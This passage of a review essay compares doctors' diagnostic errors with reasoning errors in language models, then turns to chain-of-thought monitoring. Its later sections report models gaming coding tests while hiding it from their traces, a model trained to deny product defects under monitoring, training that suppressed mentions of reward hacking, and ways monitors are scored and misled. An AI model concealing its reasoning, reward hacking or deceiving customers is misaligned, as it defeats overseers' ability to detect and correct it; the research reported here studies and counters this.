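Diagnostic errors occurred in 28 of the 163 cases with a fault (17%) and in 6 of the 84 without one (7%). A fault is therefore some reason to doubt a diagnosis, but 135 cases had a fault and no diagnostic error. The reviewers also found it hard to agree on whether a case contained a fault. When two of them read the same 25 records, their kappa was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

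The researchers then asked the treating doctors, who were residents, to explain the faults, and classified the causes of 476 of them:

- In 58%, the doctor acted deliberately and did not know that the action was wrong. The researchers call these "mistakes".
- In 26%, the doctor had the right plan but forgot a step or carried it out incorrectly.
- In 12%, the doctor reported having done the check without writing it down.
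- In 4%, the doctor knowingly departed from good practice.

Some of the 58% is evidence of missing knowledge. One resident never checked for a particular change in the pulse, believing that it was never important. But the same category includes a resident who skipped a blood test for clots and explained, "I already had a diagnosis for the patient," which is closer to premature closure. The residents also explained their decisions months later and, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, may have given plausible causes rather than remembered ones.

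The 12% matters to anyone who judges reasoning from a written record. In those cases the reviewers found a fault, but if the doctors remembered correctly, it was in the notes and not in what they had done.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors make these errors. One side, whose best-known advocate is the emergency physician Pat Croskerry, blames biases in fast thinking. One example is anchoring, in which a doctor sticks to a first impression despite later evidence. Ely, Graber and Croskerry argue that doctors rely on fast thinking for most clinical work, and that it is useful but prone to error, especially when a situation feels familiar and the doctor becomes overconfident. On this view, slow analysis should catch the error if the doctor notices the need for it.

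Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, cite a study of malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnoses in emergency departments, which found cognitive factors in 96% of cases. That figure covers all kinds of thinking mistakes, so it does not show that biases caused the missed or delayed diagnoses. Hartigan and colleagues also accept that analytical reasoning has weaknesses. For example, a doctor who carefully follows the probabilities will still miss some rare diseases that look like common ones.

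*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) argues that both fast and slow thinking produce errors, because the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge. It rejects the idea that fast thinking makes the errors and slow thinking corrects them. In a related review, Pelaccia and colleagues compare the two kinds of thinking to engines and knowledge to the fuel. By knowledge they mean experience of many patients more than textbook learning. An older specialist may reason no better in general than a medical student, but has thousands of cases to draw on.

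If biases in fast thinking cause most errors, doctors should diagnose more accurately when they slow down, and learning to recognize biases should help them even if they learn nothing new about disease. If missing knowledge is the main cause, extra time should help little, because a doctor cannot work out a missing fact by thinking longer. Experience with the particular disease should matter most, whether the diagnosis is fast or slow.

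The timing studies fit the knowledge view somewhat better than the bias view. Faster diagnoses were more often correct, and medical graduates did better on diseases they had met before. However, the faster diagnoses could have been correct more often because those cases were easier, and the bias view is also consistent with experience helping. Hartigan and colleagues say that experience makes fast thinking more accurate, but also that experienced doctors commit to a diagnosis earlier, which exposes them to premature closure.

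Part of the dispute is about what counts as missing knowledge. A doctor who diagnoses shingles without asking about earlier outbreaks in the same place may never have learned that recurrence points to herpes simplex, or may know it and not think of it. In the heart-attack simulation, the students who got the diagnosis wrong knew the typical symptoms as well as those who got it right, which is evidence against a simple lack of knowledge. They may still have lacked *access* to that knowledge, but that description covers almost any failure to use what one knows, including many that Croskerry would call biases.

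### How little confidence falls on hard cases

To check a first impression, a doctor needs some sense of when it might be wrong. Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013; not the Meyer who ran the simulation) tested whether doctors have this sense in *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, by giving 118 internists two easier and two harder written cases. The doctors got 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones right, while their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 7.2 to 6.4.

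Confidence also fell, but by less than one point, while accuracy fell by about nine-tenths. With only four cases, the exact size of the gap may not carry over to everyday practice. Even so, a reader should not take a confident tone in a doctor's notes as evidence that the diagnosis is right. In Kourtidis and colleagues' experiments, family doctors asked for less information when they were more certain, so overconfidence may also make an error harder to discover.

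### Experts and models review medical reasoning

Unlike reviewers of hospital records, reviewers of a model's reasoning can collect a written explanation for every answer, right or wrong. Three large reviews from 2025 did this, but they defined errors so differently that their error rates are not comparable.

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, gave GPT-4, a 2023 model, real notes on cancer patients. They asked it to extract facts, draw conclusions or recommend treatment, reasoning step by step. Two annotators looked for the first departure from valid clinical reasoning in each response, and found errors in 23.1% of responses. Failures of reasoning made up 85.4% of the errors (19.7% of all responses), and the rest were failures to understand the question or the note.

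Confirmation bias was among the most common types of error, making up about 32% of those on the tasks that required GPT-4 to draw conclusions. Two blinded clinicians rated 487 treatment recommendations for their likely effect on the patient, and gave lower ratings to those with reasoning errors. The error labels come from psychology, but their definitions differ slightly from the usual ones. Kenaston and colleagues count it as premature closure when GPT-4 reaches an appropriate answer without enough evidence, whereas Graber and colleagues looked for premature closure in diagnoses that had turned out to be wrong.

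Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, compared models' traces with the reasons that doctors gave in 897 published case reports. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether each of the doctors' reasons appeared in the trace. A physician checked 89 of its decisions and agreed with 84. The score for one case is:

recall = doctors' reasons found in the trace / all the doctors' reasons

If a report gives three reasons and the trace mentions one, recall is 33%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average recall, 64.2%, so on average it left out more than a third of the doctors' reasons. The traces most often lacked a possible diagnosis, or a symptom that would have ruled out a common disease. In one case, the patient had Still's disease, an inflammatory illness, but a smaller model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The doctors had ruled out that infection because the rash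 was salmon-coloured and worsened whenever the fever rose, an argument missing from the model's trace.

Doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so the standard in this study is answer-first reasoning. A trace with low recall differs from how doctors justify a diagnosis, but it may not differ from how they reach one. Recall also ignores any false reasons that a model adds.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the average score of 82 models (86.3%), though the drop was small for the strongest, such as 2.1 points for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then used OpenAI's o3 to look for three kinds of error in the reasoning of four models on three tasks:

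- Hallucination, a claim that neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge supports, appeared in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and 23% to 28% of the others'.
- Omission of an important fact from the record appeared in 1.7% to 3.0% of traces from three models.
- Incompleteness, reasoning too thin to justify the answer, appeared in 0.5% or less of those three models' traces.

The fourth model, Me-LLaMA, had been trained mainly to answer medical questions and did far worse, with omissions in 88% of its traces and incomplete reasoning in 97%. A clinical expert checked a sample of 200 and confirmed at least 97% of the errors that o3 had flagged. This shows that o3 rarely raised false alarms, but not how many errors it missed. Omissions are particularly easy to miss, which may be one reason the other models' omission rate is so low compared with the missing third in *MedCaseReasoning*.

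Smaller expert reviews found other errors. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), an oncologist found fabricated references and overconfident statements even in the output of high-scoring systems. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated a top model's reasoning on four prediction tasks and scored it higher for completeness than for accuracy and safety on all four. When the model predicted from discharge notes whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, its reasoning scored 3.93 out of 5 for completeness and 2.80 for accuracy and safety.

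### Whether models make the same mistakes as doctors

The dispute over bias and knowledge also applies to models. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong diagnoses from seven models by cause. Missing knowledge accounted for 32.3% of errors by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model, but only 4.2% of GPT-4o's and none of two Claude models'. The stronger models' errors mostly came from ignoring or misreading important clues. As with doctors, reviewers have difficulty telling these causes apart, since a model may ignore a clue because it has not learned what the clue means.

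A newer model made far fewer errors, at least on examination questions. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British examination for physicians, asking each question three times in a fast mode and three times in a mode that reasons at length. The model gave 30 wrong answers out of 579 in the fast mode and 16 out of 579 in the slower mode. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced each answer, classified the explanations. The most common errors in the fast mode were contradicting the question and choosing a disease that was merely familiar. Flawed or incomplete chains of logic made up a larger share of errors in the slower mode, but with so few errors, this difference may be due to chance.

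Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, go further and say that models fail in the same ways as inexperienced doctors. They tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases and found anchoring, premature closure and a tendency to stop searching after one plausible explanation. However, they classified the errors with a list inspired by Croskerry's work on doctors, so some of the resemblance comes from the list itself. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) more carefully argues that the errors look alike, but that models' errors come from statistical patterns in their training data rather than human psychology.

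### The signs that errors leave

The table lists six kinds of error, the sign a reader might find in a doctor's notes or a model's trace, and the evidence that each occurs.

| Error | Sign in the text | Documented in |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | The author names one diagnosis early and never seriously tests it | Both: doctors (Graber and colleagues) and models (Braitsch and colleagues) |
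| Missing alternatives | A plausible disease is absent | Both: doctors (Zwaan and colleagues) and models (*MedCaseReasoning*) |
| Evidence bent to fit | The author describes an unclear finding as typical, or explains away a contrary one | Both: doctors (Hartigan and colleagues) and models (Kenaston and colleagues) |
| Invented evidence | The text contains a finding or reference that does not exist | Mainly models (Wu, Xie and colleagues); in doctors, misperceived signs on X-rays |
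| A conclusion that does not follow | The stated facts do not support the answer | Both: doctors (Zwaan and colleagues) and models (Diyasena and colleagues) |
| Unjustified confidence | The wording is certain but the evidence is thin | Both: doctors (Meyer, Payne and colleagues) and models (*Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*) |

Some of the entries for doctors are based on single examples or small studies. Hartigan and colleagues cite a small study in which emergency residents were more likely than senior doctors to reach a quick diagnosis by explaining away findings that did not fit. One of Zwaan and colleagues' residents relied on a sputum test taken after the patient had started antibiotics, which was too late for the result to be conclusive. The reviews show that models invent evidence and draw conclusions that do not follow even without the pushes that Cox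 and colleagues used.

A reader who has only the written reasoning can catch a conclusion that does not follow from it. To catch invented or distorted evidence, the reader also needs access to the patient's record and sometimes to the patient. *Does inappropriate selectivity in information use relate to diagnostic errors* found that failing to consider all the information or all the possible diagnoses was a major contributor to errors in diagnosing breathless patients. A reader will notice such an omission only by knowing what should have been considered.

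### Errors that leave no sign

Premature closure can be invisible in the text, because an author who never doubted shingles may still add the customary sentence dismissing herpes simplex. The text also shows no sign of a suggestion the author doesn't mention, or of misplaced confidence when the author simply states the diagnosis.

Evidence that nobody looked for is just as hard to notice. In Braitsch and colleagues' three-round test, models had to request each piece of clinical information before giving a diagnosis. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69), although this may be because better models are both more thorough and more accurate.

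The reasoning traces gave little indication of when answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,008 traces from the 17 models that showed their full reasoning, using a ten-point scale for clinical reasoning. The researchers checked 50 of them. About 91% of the traces reached the threshold for high quality, but average accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%. Models with better traces did tend to be more accurate (correlation 0.56).

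Claude found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of the traces. It judged each trace against the information the model had at the time. The researchers left incomplete investigation off the list of errors because they measured it separately. A model that never asked for a genetic test could therefore reason well from what it had seen, score highly, and still get the diagnosis wrong.

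## Trials of slowing down, reflection and training

A doctor or a model that answers early and wrongly may still catch the mistake by thinking again. The timing studies cannot show how often this works, because people also take longer over cases they find hard. Researchers have therefore run trials in which they tell some doctors to slow down, use a checklist or reflect in a set way, and compare them with doctors given no such instruction. With models, researchers can also change the training so that a reader can learn more from the written reasoning about what the model will do.

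### Telling doctors to slow down

In a 2014 trial, Norman and colleagues told some residents to work as quickly as they could and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent longer on the cases but was no more accurate. Hartigan and colleagues describe two similar trials. In one, emergency physicians and residents did no better when they had more time and no interruptions. In the other, trainees and senior doctors slowed down on cases written to provoke biased thinking, but their accuracy did not improve.

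Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave trainee jaw and face surgeons in Peshawar either 15 or 30 minutes to diagnose ten written cases. The two groups made similar numbers of errors. With only 18 trainees in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The difference in pace was also small, with the fast group averaging 52 seconds per case and the slow group 68, both well under their limits. In another part of the study, fourth-year trainees made significantly fewer errors than first-year trainees.

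In 2015, Monteiro and colleagues tested whether doctors could improve their accuracy by saving extra time for the cases that need it. Residents diagnosed cases as fast as possible and could then reopen any they wished. This barely raised their overall accuracy. The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong, since they had taken longer over those cases and were more likely to reopen them. But they made errors in about half the cases and changed their diagnosis in only 8% of those.

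Extreme haste seems to cause errors. ALQahtani and colleagues repeatedly told novices that they were falling behind, and the novices became less accurate. The warnings may have made them anxious as well as hurried, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of time alone.

### Bias training and checklists

Another approach is to teach doctors about the biases that may mislead them. Courses teach residents to name and define biases, according to Hartigan and colleagues, but researchers often did not check whether the residents then made fewer mistakes. When they did, the results were mostly disappointing. Training medical students to catch their own biases did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases, and a workshop did not make family medicine residents better at recognizing their risk of bias with real patients.

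The clearest success is a randomized trial by Jenkins, in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. The trial's written cases tested for specific biases, which probably favoured people who had just studied those biases.

In 2013, Shimizu and colleagues compared two kinds of checklist. One contained general questions, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of intuitive thinking, and had no significant benefit. The other listed possible diagnoses for the case and improved accuracy. This result, like that of the early lists in Kostopoulou and colleagues' trial, fits the view that doctors mainly need help bringing the right disease to mind. However, Khan and colleagues found no significant benefit from lists of diagnoses, again with 18 trainees per group, and cite a study of electrocardiograms in which checklists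 made no significant difference either.

### Structured reflection

Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues developed a more demanding exercise. Versions of it differ, but the doctor usually works through these steps:

1. Write down the first diagnosis that comes to mind and reread the case.
2. List the findings that support this diagnosis and those that speak against it.
3. Name other possible diagnoses.
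4. List the findings for and against each of them.
5. Rank all the diagnoses and choose a final one.

In this exercise, the doctor has to look for findings that do not fit the first answer. A doctor told only to be thorough could instead reread the case and collect more support for that answer.

In Mamede and colleagues' trials, reflection helped residents diagnose complex cases but made no difference on simple ones, which they could already solve. It also helped residents who had been misled by a similar earlier case or by a striking detail that pointed to the wrong disease. Reflection did not help medical students on complex cases.

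In a large trial, Ilgen and colleagues told students, residents and senior doctors either to trust their sense of familiarity or to search the case in a directed way. They found no overall benefit from the directed search, which resembled Mamede's exercise but did not explicitly require participants to consider findings that favoured another diagnosis.

Two other experiments reported large gains from extra time to reflect, but participants in both also received new clinical information during that time, which may account for much of the improvement. A doctor who learns that the patient has had three earlier outbreaks has more evidence than one who rereads the same note.

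### Thirty diagnoses corrected and forty spoiled

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, counted how many diagnoses reflection changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. They gave 186 students in Dublin written cases of appendicitis, an amoebic liver infection, colon cancer and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). One group gave only a first impression. The other two went through the full reflection exercise, one naming two alternative diagnoses and the other up to six.

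| Group | First diagnosis correct (%) | Final diagnosis correct (%) | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Two alternatives | 49 | 42 | 70 |
| Six alternatives | 45 | 41 | 72 |

The final diagnoses of the three groups did not differ significantly. The students who reflected kept their first diagnosis 83% of the time. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The tally includes no changes from one wrong diagnosis to another, so it may understate how often students changed their diagnoses.

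The students wrote down the correct diagnosis in about 70% of cases but chose it in only about 40% (see the last column of the table). Lambe and colleagues point out that making more guesses raises the chance that one is right. Still, the students' main difficulty was telling which of their candidates was correct. They had listed evidence for and against each one, as Mamede's exercise requires, so listing evidence is not enough by itself.

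Lambe and colleagues suggest that students already reason analytically, so their "first impressions" came from slow thinking, and reflection had little to add. They also note that the cases were difficult but not complex, meaning that no patient had two diseases at once.

Missing knowledge explains more of the pattern. When checking a diagnosis of shingles, a doctor who knows why three earlier outbreaks matter may list them as a finding against it, but a doctor who doesn't know will not. Residents are more likely than students to know such things, and they gained more from reflection. In Graber and colleagues' examination study, changing an answer tended to help, except when weaker residents faced complex questions.

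These trials favour the knowledge side of the dispute over diagnostic error. Slowing down and learning about biases helped little, as that side predicts, and reflection helped people who had relevant knowledge they had not yet used. Croskerry's side can fairly reply that reflection did undo one bias, the effect of a misleading earlier case. Most of the trials also used written cases, in which someone else had already collected the facts. Reflection cannot supply facts that a doctor never asked about, such as earlier outbreaks.

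### When a model thinks again

Users can also ask a model to check an answer it has already given. To tell whether this helps, researchers have to count the right answers it changes to wrong ones as well as the mistakes it corrects. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review, it corrects 6 of its 20 mistakes (30%) but changes 6 of its 80 right answers (7.5%) to wrong ones, so its score is still 80. A reviewer therefore needs to be more cautious about changing answers when more of the first answers are right.

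A model's review of its answer, like a doctor's, may or may not bring in new evidence. A coding agent gets new evidence when it runs its program and the program crashes, but a model that only rereads its own trace has just the facts it started with and its argument for its first answer. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that rereading would have the least effect when the model is most committed to that answer.

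Reasoning for longer before answering helps on some questions. GPT-5.2 made about half as many errors in its slow mode as in its fast one, but the two modes were separate attempts, so the slow mode did not start from an earlier answer. Extra reasoning can also do harm, as in the image questions where the early part of the trace moved models towards a wrong option. None of these experiments asked a model to review a finished answer, so they are only indirect evidence about self-review.

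### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Developers can instead try to change how a model reasons in writing. The usual reward for a good final answer does little to make a model write down what a monitor needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards reasoning traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage requires no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

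A trace is informative in this sense if it reduces uncertainty about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output, the quantity is the conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the output given only the prompt, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the trace is also known.

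To estimate this, the researchers have the model write several traces and outputs for the same prompt. They then compare how probable each output is after its own trace with how probable it is, on average, after all the traces:

reward = log (probability after its own trace / average probability after all traces)

They also divide by the length of the output. Suppose a model writes four traces about the rash. The probability of shingles is 0.9 after the trace that leads to that answer and 0.1 after each of the other three, which favour herpes simplex. The average is 0.3, so the reward for the shingles trace is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability of shingles were 0.9 after every trace, the reward would be log 1, which is 0.

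A pre-committed answer produces that second result. If the model will say "shingles" whatever it writes beforehand, even an excellent trace gets no reward for the choice of diagnosis, though it may get some for helping to predict the wording of the reply. A monitor that could not diagnose the rash itself might still learn the answer from such a trace, but the reward measures only how much the trace helps the model that wrote it.

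The method has two safeguards. The researchers cap the reward, so the model gains nothing by improving traces already in the most informative quarter. They also penalize changes in what the model outputs after a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could invent a private code in which an innocent phrase in the trace signals a particular output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) showed in an earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, that some mutual information is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, since the monitor must also be able to extract it.

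### Repairing three damaged models

The researchers tested the method on three models whose traces earlier training had made less useful. They had trained one of these, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter traces. This lowered the traces' combined score for coverage and legibility, as rated by another model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These changes in score are modest, and the model scored well even before the new training.

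A small coding model, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to write programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and to keep this out of its traces. The table shows the results with the informative reward alone and with the penalty added. "Cheats caught" is the share of cheating programs that a monitor flagged from the trace alone.

| Training | Cheating programs (%) | Correct programs (%) | Cheats caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
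|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward alone | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The reward alone caught the most cheats, but about two-thirds of that model's programs were neither correct nor cheating, presumably because they failed even the visible tests. With the penalty, undetected cheats fell from about 85% to about 17% of all programs. Most of this drop came from a change in the model's behaviour rather than from traces that revealed more. The model more often wrote traces that would have led even the damaged version to write correct code. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its trace exposes what it is doing.

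The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, had been trained on invented documents to hide product defects from customers, and was then told that a monitor would look for this in its reasoning. Before repair, the model denied real defects 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After repair, it denied them 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials. The original model had almost never lied about defects, so the repair was incomplete.

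The method also helped undamaged models. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors and probes became better at predicting from a partial trace whether a 7-billion-parameter model would respond safely.

It had less effect on whether the traces influenced the answer. The researchers looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 0.10. On ethical questions, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces in which they found at least one such passage rose from 15% to 18%, well within the margin of error, while the traces almost doubled in length. A model can therefore become easier to monitor even though most of its reasoning still follows an answer that is largely settled.

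### Rewarding a trace for looking good

Anwar and colleagues' method rewards a trace for predicting the output, so a trace that states a plan to cheat earns a good reward if the model then cheats. If a grader instead marks the trace down because the plan looks bad, the model can improve its score by giving up the plan or by no longer mentioning it, and the grader may not be able to tell which happened.

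The effect on written reasoning depends on the training. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that models learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, but their traces stayed legible under pressure in others. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) reports general improvements from using a monitor-based reward in training designed to make influences on the answer easier to detect. Rewarding a trace for helping a monitor reach the right verdict is different from rewarding it for pleasing a grader.

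Google measured the harm in a small training run that was not part of any released model. According to its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that grading the traces caused the drop in mentions.

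OpenAI disclosed that it had done something similar by accident: during the training of several recent models, the AI graders that helped set the rewards could see the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's argument that this probably did little damage. OpenAI found that seeing the traces had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in monitorability, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

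Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining worry is about rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowered the score each time, that would affect 15 in every million training attempts (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish, and OpenAI's two checks would probably miss this.

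Redwood Research puts the chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. If it did, developers would have lost an early warning about the model's goals, but a monitor would probably still see signs in the trace when the model attempted a harmful action. In OpenAI's own experiments, larger amounts of grading did not substantially change several other properties of traces, but rare admissions may be more sensitive to training than those properties.

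Like OpenAI, Anthropic accidentally exposed traces to the reward, in 8% of training episodes for three models, including Mythos. Hiding traces from graders completely would not solve the whole problem, because training on outputs alone can change how a model writes its traces, and a new model can pick up habits from an older model's text. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace.

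### Which results hold for both doctors and models

In both fields, more reasoning helps mainly on hard problems that the doctor or model has the knowledge to solve. In Mamede and colleagues' study, it helped residents on complex cases but not simple ones. In Cox and colleagues' study, written reasoning helped models most on logical deduction. In both fields, added reasoning has also sometimes led away from a right answer.

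The poor results of bias training come only from medicine and may not apply to models. A doctor gets a workshop or a course, whereas a developer can train a model on a very large number of examples. The finding that about as many answers were spoiled as corrected comes from medical students working on four difficult cases, which is too little evidence to predict how a model would do.

Only the research on models shows that rewards can make written reasoning either more or less informative. Grading doctors on how thorough their notes look might also produce better-looking notes without better diagnoses, but none of these medical trials tested that.

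## Tests of people and models who judge written reasoning

An informative trace is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested doctors who judge other doctors' reasoning, radiologists who read a model's explanations, and models that monitor other models. The doctors barely agreed on what was wrong with a piece of reasoning. Model monitors can do well when the trace contains the evidence they need, but the newest models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out any reasoning.

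### Experts looking for bias

In a 2017 experiment, Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 doctors familiar with diagnostic error to read eight accounts of how a doctor had assessed a patient and to pick from a list any biases they saw, such as anchoring. The ending implied that the diagnosis was right in half the cases and wrong in the other half.

The participants agreed hardly more than chance on which biases were present, with kappa between 0.000 and 0.044 for individual biases. They reported an average of 3.45 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed wrong and 1.75 when it seemed right. How a case ended can't change how the doctor had reasoned beforehand, so the participants probably reported the extra biases because of hindsight.

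The reviewers in Zwaan and colleagues' study of breathless patients agreed somewhat more, with a kappa of 0.28, but they only had to decide whether a case contained a fault. A reviewer who names a bias has to guess what the doctor was thinking. Counts of particular biases are therefore somewhat suspect, including the share of GPT-4's errors that Kenaston and colleagues' annotators attributed to confirmation bias.

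*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* also found that knowing the outcome affects how doctors judge past cases. The effect may be larger in real reviews than in short written cases, because a full record gives the reviewer more places to find a warning sign. For example, a reviewer who knows that the patient had a heart attack may treat an unusual heart tracing as a warning sign, even though it could have meant many things at the time.

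### Radiologists reading a model's explanation

A 2026 trial in *npj Digital Medicine* gave radiologists diagnostic advice from a language model, with the explanation in different formats. The format affected the radiologists' accuracy and how often they relied on wrong advice.

These two outcomes can move in different directions. Suppose radiologists working alone diagnose 70 of 100 scans correctly, and a model diagnoses 80 correctly. If the model's explanations persuade them to accept all its diagnoses, their accuracy rises to 80%, but they also accept all 20 of its mistakes. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped, even though the radiologists no longer checked them.

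### How OpenAI scores a monitor

Nobody knows which biases affected the doctors in Zwaan and colleagues' cases, so we can't tell which participants were right. Researchers who test model monitors can avoid this problem by setting up tasks where they know the correct verdict. OpenAI introduced a set of such tests in December 2025, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released much of the set to other researchers in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They define monitorability more narrowly than AISI does, as a monitor's ability to predict one particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

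In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of question:

- Intervention: the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
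- Outcome property: the researchers can measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly clears a model that did nothing of the kind:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks. The monitor catches 40 of the cheats and clears 855 of the 950 honest attempts. Its score is the product of those two rates, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 95% of the tasks but would score 0. One that flagged everything would also score 0, and one that guessed by coin toss would score 0.25.

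A monitor can score well even if most of its alarms are false. The monitor in this example raises 135 alarms, and 95 of them are false. A developer who has to investigate every alarm would need to know how many are false as well as the score.

### Separating a hint's effect from chance

Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model may give the hinted answer for other reasons. OpenAI has the model attempt each question 30 times without the hint and 30 times with it, and calculates the difference:

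total effect = rate with the hint − rate without it

If the model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and 18 of 30 with it, the effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. About a third of the 18 answers would have occurred anyway, so it would be unfair to expect the monitor to attribute all of them to the hint. Nisbett and Wilson faced the same problem with their word cues, but they could not ask each student the same question 60 times.

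OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hint appeared to have any positive effect. But even a hint that does nothing will look effective by chance on about half the questions. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the attempts on each question to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, and score the monitor on the rest. If they used the same attempts for both, questions that passed by luck would make the effect look larger than it was.

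This correction changed one of OpenAI's results. Monitors had seemed to get worse at noticing a model's deliberate wrong answers late in a training run, but by then the model had mostly stopped giving them. Many of its remaining mistakes were ordinary ones, and the test had penalized the monitors for not flagging them as deliberate.

### What a trace adds to a record of actions

OpenAI gives its monitors either the trace alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. In the tests of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors given the trace did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs. Longer traces also generally made a model easier to monitor. OpenAI had found the same in December 2025.

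OpenAI says many highly destructive actions are incriminating on their own, so a monitor does not always need the trace. The trace is most useful when an action could have an innocent explanation. For example, if a model does badly on a piece of safety research, the output alone can't show whether the model lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

A trace can also mislead a monitor. In one coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol's honest attempts looked suspicious because the model had tried shortcuts and then removed them. In another test, the monitor had to decide whether the model got the user's approval before taking certain actions, and in two long traces it was confused about the order of events or which actions counted. The monitorability score therefore depends on the monitor's skill as well as the trace, and a difference between two models may come from a few mistakes by the monitor.

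### Why an incomplete trace can still be enough

A monitor does not need a fully faithful trace. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can supply that missing step can still follow the trace. They add that full faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, and that OpenAI cares about it only as far as it affects monitoring.

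METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, similarly concluded in 2025 that traces can be highly informative even when they are not fully faithful. How informative they are depends on how difficult the task is. If a hint gives the answer directly, like Anthropic's remark about a Stanford professor, a model can use it without mentioning it. If the model first has to decode the hint through a long calculation, it probably has to write that calculation in the trace, where a monitor can read it.

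This is Korbak and colleagues' argument from necessity, applied to hints. They argue that if a model needs a trace to solve a problem, the trace must contain the reasoning the model uses to solve it. The value of monitoring traces therefore depends partly on how hard a problem the model can solve without writing one.

### How much models can do without writing

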